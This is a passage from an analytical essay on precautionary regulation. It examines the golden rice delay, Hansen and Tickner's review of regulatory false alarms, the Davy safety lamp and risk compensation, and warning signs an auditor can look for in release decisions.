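The estimate therefore rests on cautious assumptions about how well the rice would work but optimistic ones about when farmers could have grown it. Critics objected that golden rice was not ready in 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by then. They also argued that regulation slowed the breeding itself, because it made testing many engineered lines at once too expensive.

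The reply has some merit, but breeders' expectations are weak evidence of what would have happened without the rules. Versions of the rice contain from 1.6 to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and researchers developed richer lines only after the 1999 prototype. If breeders would have needed until 2008 under any rules, regulation caused only four of the ten years of delay. The undiscounted loss would then be about 0.8 million life-years, which is still very large.

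Critics also said that people could get vitamin A in other ways. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that golden rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives existed everywhere, and they note that the Philippines has reduced vitamin A deficiency. But the deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where they think the rice could be a cheaper part of the solution, even if other measures also work.

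They also calculated how costly the Indian government must have thought golden rice would be for waiting to make sense. If *V* is the net benefit of introducing it, *i* the discount rate, *a* the yearly rate at which the uncertainty is resolved and *q* the chance that the fears prove unfounded, the perceived cost must be at least

*V* × [*i* + (1 − *q*) × *a*] / (*i* + *a*)

The implied cost is $1.7 billion, assuming a net benefit of $2.76 billion, a discount rate of about 3 per cent, an expected wait of ten years and a 50 per cent chance that the fears are unfounded. Wesseler and Zilberman interpret this cost as a measure of the opposition's power. They infer it from their assumptions about how governments decide, and nobody has observed it directly. If the chance that the fears are unfounded were 90 per cent, the figure would be about $0.8 billion.

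The formula also suggests that opponents gain by raising new objections just before a decision. If the government expects an answer within one year instead of ten, a perceived cost of $1.4 billion is enough to make it wait.

The Philippines gave golden rice a commercial permit in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the state institute that helped develop the rice. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024. TRT World reports that the court cited conflicting scientific views and barred commercial growing until the agencies involved submitted "proof of safety" and met all legal requirements. PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

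### How many alarms were false

The delay to golden rice may have been unusually harmful, or it may have been one of many like it. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators act against hazards that turn out not to exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. Most came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation.

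A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Adding up the verdicts in Hansen and Tickner's list gives:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
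| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

One of the four was a 1971 decision to have farmers plant more maize, because officials wrongly expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest again. The others were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, officials' long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and the 1976 American swine flu vaccination programme.

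The vaccination programme looks more like deployment too early. After a small outbreak at an army base, the government set out to vaccinate everyone in the country. One of its advisers suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have been a release condition. Others thought distribution would then take too long. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner report one case of the disease per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one per million unvaccinated people. That implies very roughly 160 to 400 extra cases. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner reasonably doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists believed at the time.

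The review of 88 cases concludes that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. It shows that critics of regulation often chose bad examples of false alarms, including acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. But it can't show how often precautionary decisions are mistaken, because the cases are not a representative sample of those decisions. It also can't show that false alarms are rarer than missed hazards, because the first *Late lessons* volume included only missed hazards.

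Four false alarms out of 88 is also probably too low a count, even for this sample. If half of the uncertain cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on all of them, there would be 20 false alarms. Genetically modified organisms are among those uncertain cases, so the review would not count a needless delay to golden rice. It also would not count an excessive response to a small but real risk, or a useful product that a company abandoned before anyone complained.

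Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the original version of the study for labelling many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they remain confident that there are few real false alarms.

Some of their cases also show that regulators can avoid both errors. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism but can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators kept nitrites legal but required producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no level of these substances that inspectors could confirm.

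### The miners' safety lamp

A decision can also fail because a safeguard exposes more people to the hazard. The usual example is the safety lamp that Humphry Davy designed in 1815, after a series of explosions in English coal mines. Its flame burned inside a fine wire gauze, which absorbed enough heat to keep the flame from igniting gas outside. According to a common claim, the lamp led mine owners to open more dangerous seams, so more miners died.

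A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that mine accidents in Durham and Northumberland had killed 447 people in the 18 years before the safety lamp was introduced and 538 in the 18 years after. It also said that mines were producing much more coal, and that owners had used the lamp to work seams once avoided because they held so much gas.

The committee's account is fairly direct evidence that the lamp opened dangerous seams, but the rise in deaths is much weaker evidence that it made mining more dangerous. Deaths rose by 20 per cent, so if output rose by more than that, deaths per tonne of coal fell. Records of earlier deaths were incomplete, so better counting may explain part of the rise. The committee also had no comparison between similar mines with and without the lamp. Some explosions happened because the gauze was damaged or a strong draught blew the flame through it, and these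 were caused by the safeguard failing rather than by greater exposure.

Like other safeguards that encourage use, the lamp could have raised total deaths while making existing miners safer. Suppose 1,000 miners each face a 0.5 per cent chance of death a year, and a lamp halves it. Owners then hire another 1,000 miners for gassier seams, where the risk is 0.6 per cent even with the lamp. Yearly deaths rise from 5 to 8.5, although the average risk falls from 0.5 to about 0.43 per cent. An auditor should therefore record the number of people exposed, the risk to each and the total harm separately, and ask whether the extra coal was worth the extra deaths.

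*Risk compensation* is a different effect, in which people behave less carefully because they feel protected. In 1975 Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws did reduce deaths, and they found no significant evidence of more dangerous driving. Risk compensation is possible, but a safeguard alone is not evidence of it. Mine owners chose which seams to work, so more deaths would not show that the miners had become careless.

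### Warning signs

An auditor can often find signs of trouble in the documents behind a decision before anyone knows the outcome. One sign is that people rewrote a release condition after the technology failed it. The space shuttle's designers intended that hot gas would never erode the rubber seals in its booster rockets. When seals came back eroded, NASA decided that some erosion was acceptable and kept flying, and in 1986 a seal failure destroyed *Challenger*. New evidence can justify a change, however. The United States dropped the warning on saccharin after researchers learned that the way it causes cancer in rats does not seem to apply to humans. When a space agency or an AI developer changes a condition, the auditor should compare the dates and check whether new evidence about the hazard prompted the change, or only the failure itself.

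Waiting for a safeguard that has no delivery date is also a bad sign. If a safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is ten years, and there is a 35 per cent chance that it will take longer. If waiting is worthwhile for only eight years, as in the first worked example of the basic test, such a safeguard has a 43 per cent chance of arriving too late. The plan should specify who is building the safeguard, who is paying for it, and when people will reconsider the decision to wait if it is late.

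A third sign is that nobody counted the benefits forgone. An estimate for golden rice has to include the yearly benefit, how much of it people could get in other ways, and how many years of delay the decision caused. Each of these may be uncertain, but skipping the calculation amounts to treating the loss as zero. Similarly, when a company wants to deploy early, an estimate of net benefit has to include the harms, such as those to people who breathe a product's exhaust, and not just forecast sales.

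Finally, an auditor should worry if nobody has said what evidence would end a delay. The Philippine court objected to a lack of "full scientific certainty" about golden rice, according to *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*. No trial can provide that for any food, because even a very large one could miss a rare harm. The court's demand could become a usable condition for release if someone specified the tests, the passing results and who would judge them. Early deployment needs a similar condition for stopping. In 1926 the committee on leaded petrol warned that harm might appear later, but nobody was required to specify how much lead in a child's blood would end sales.
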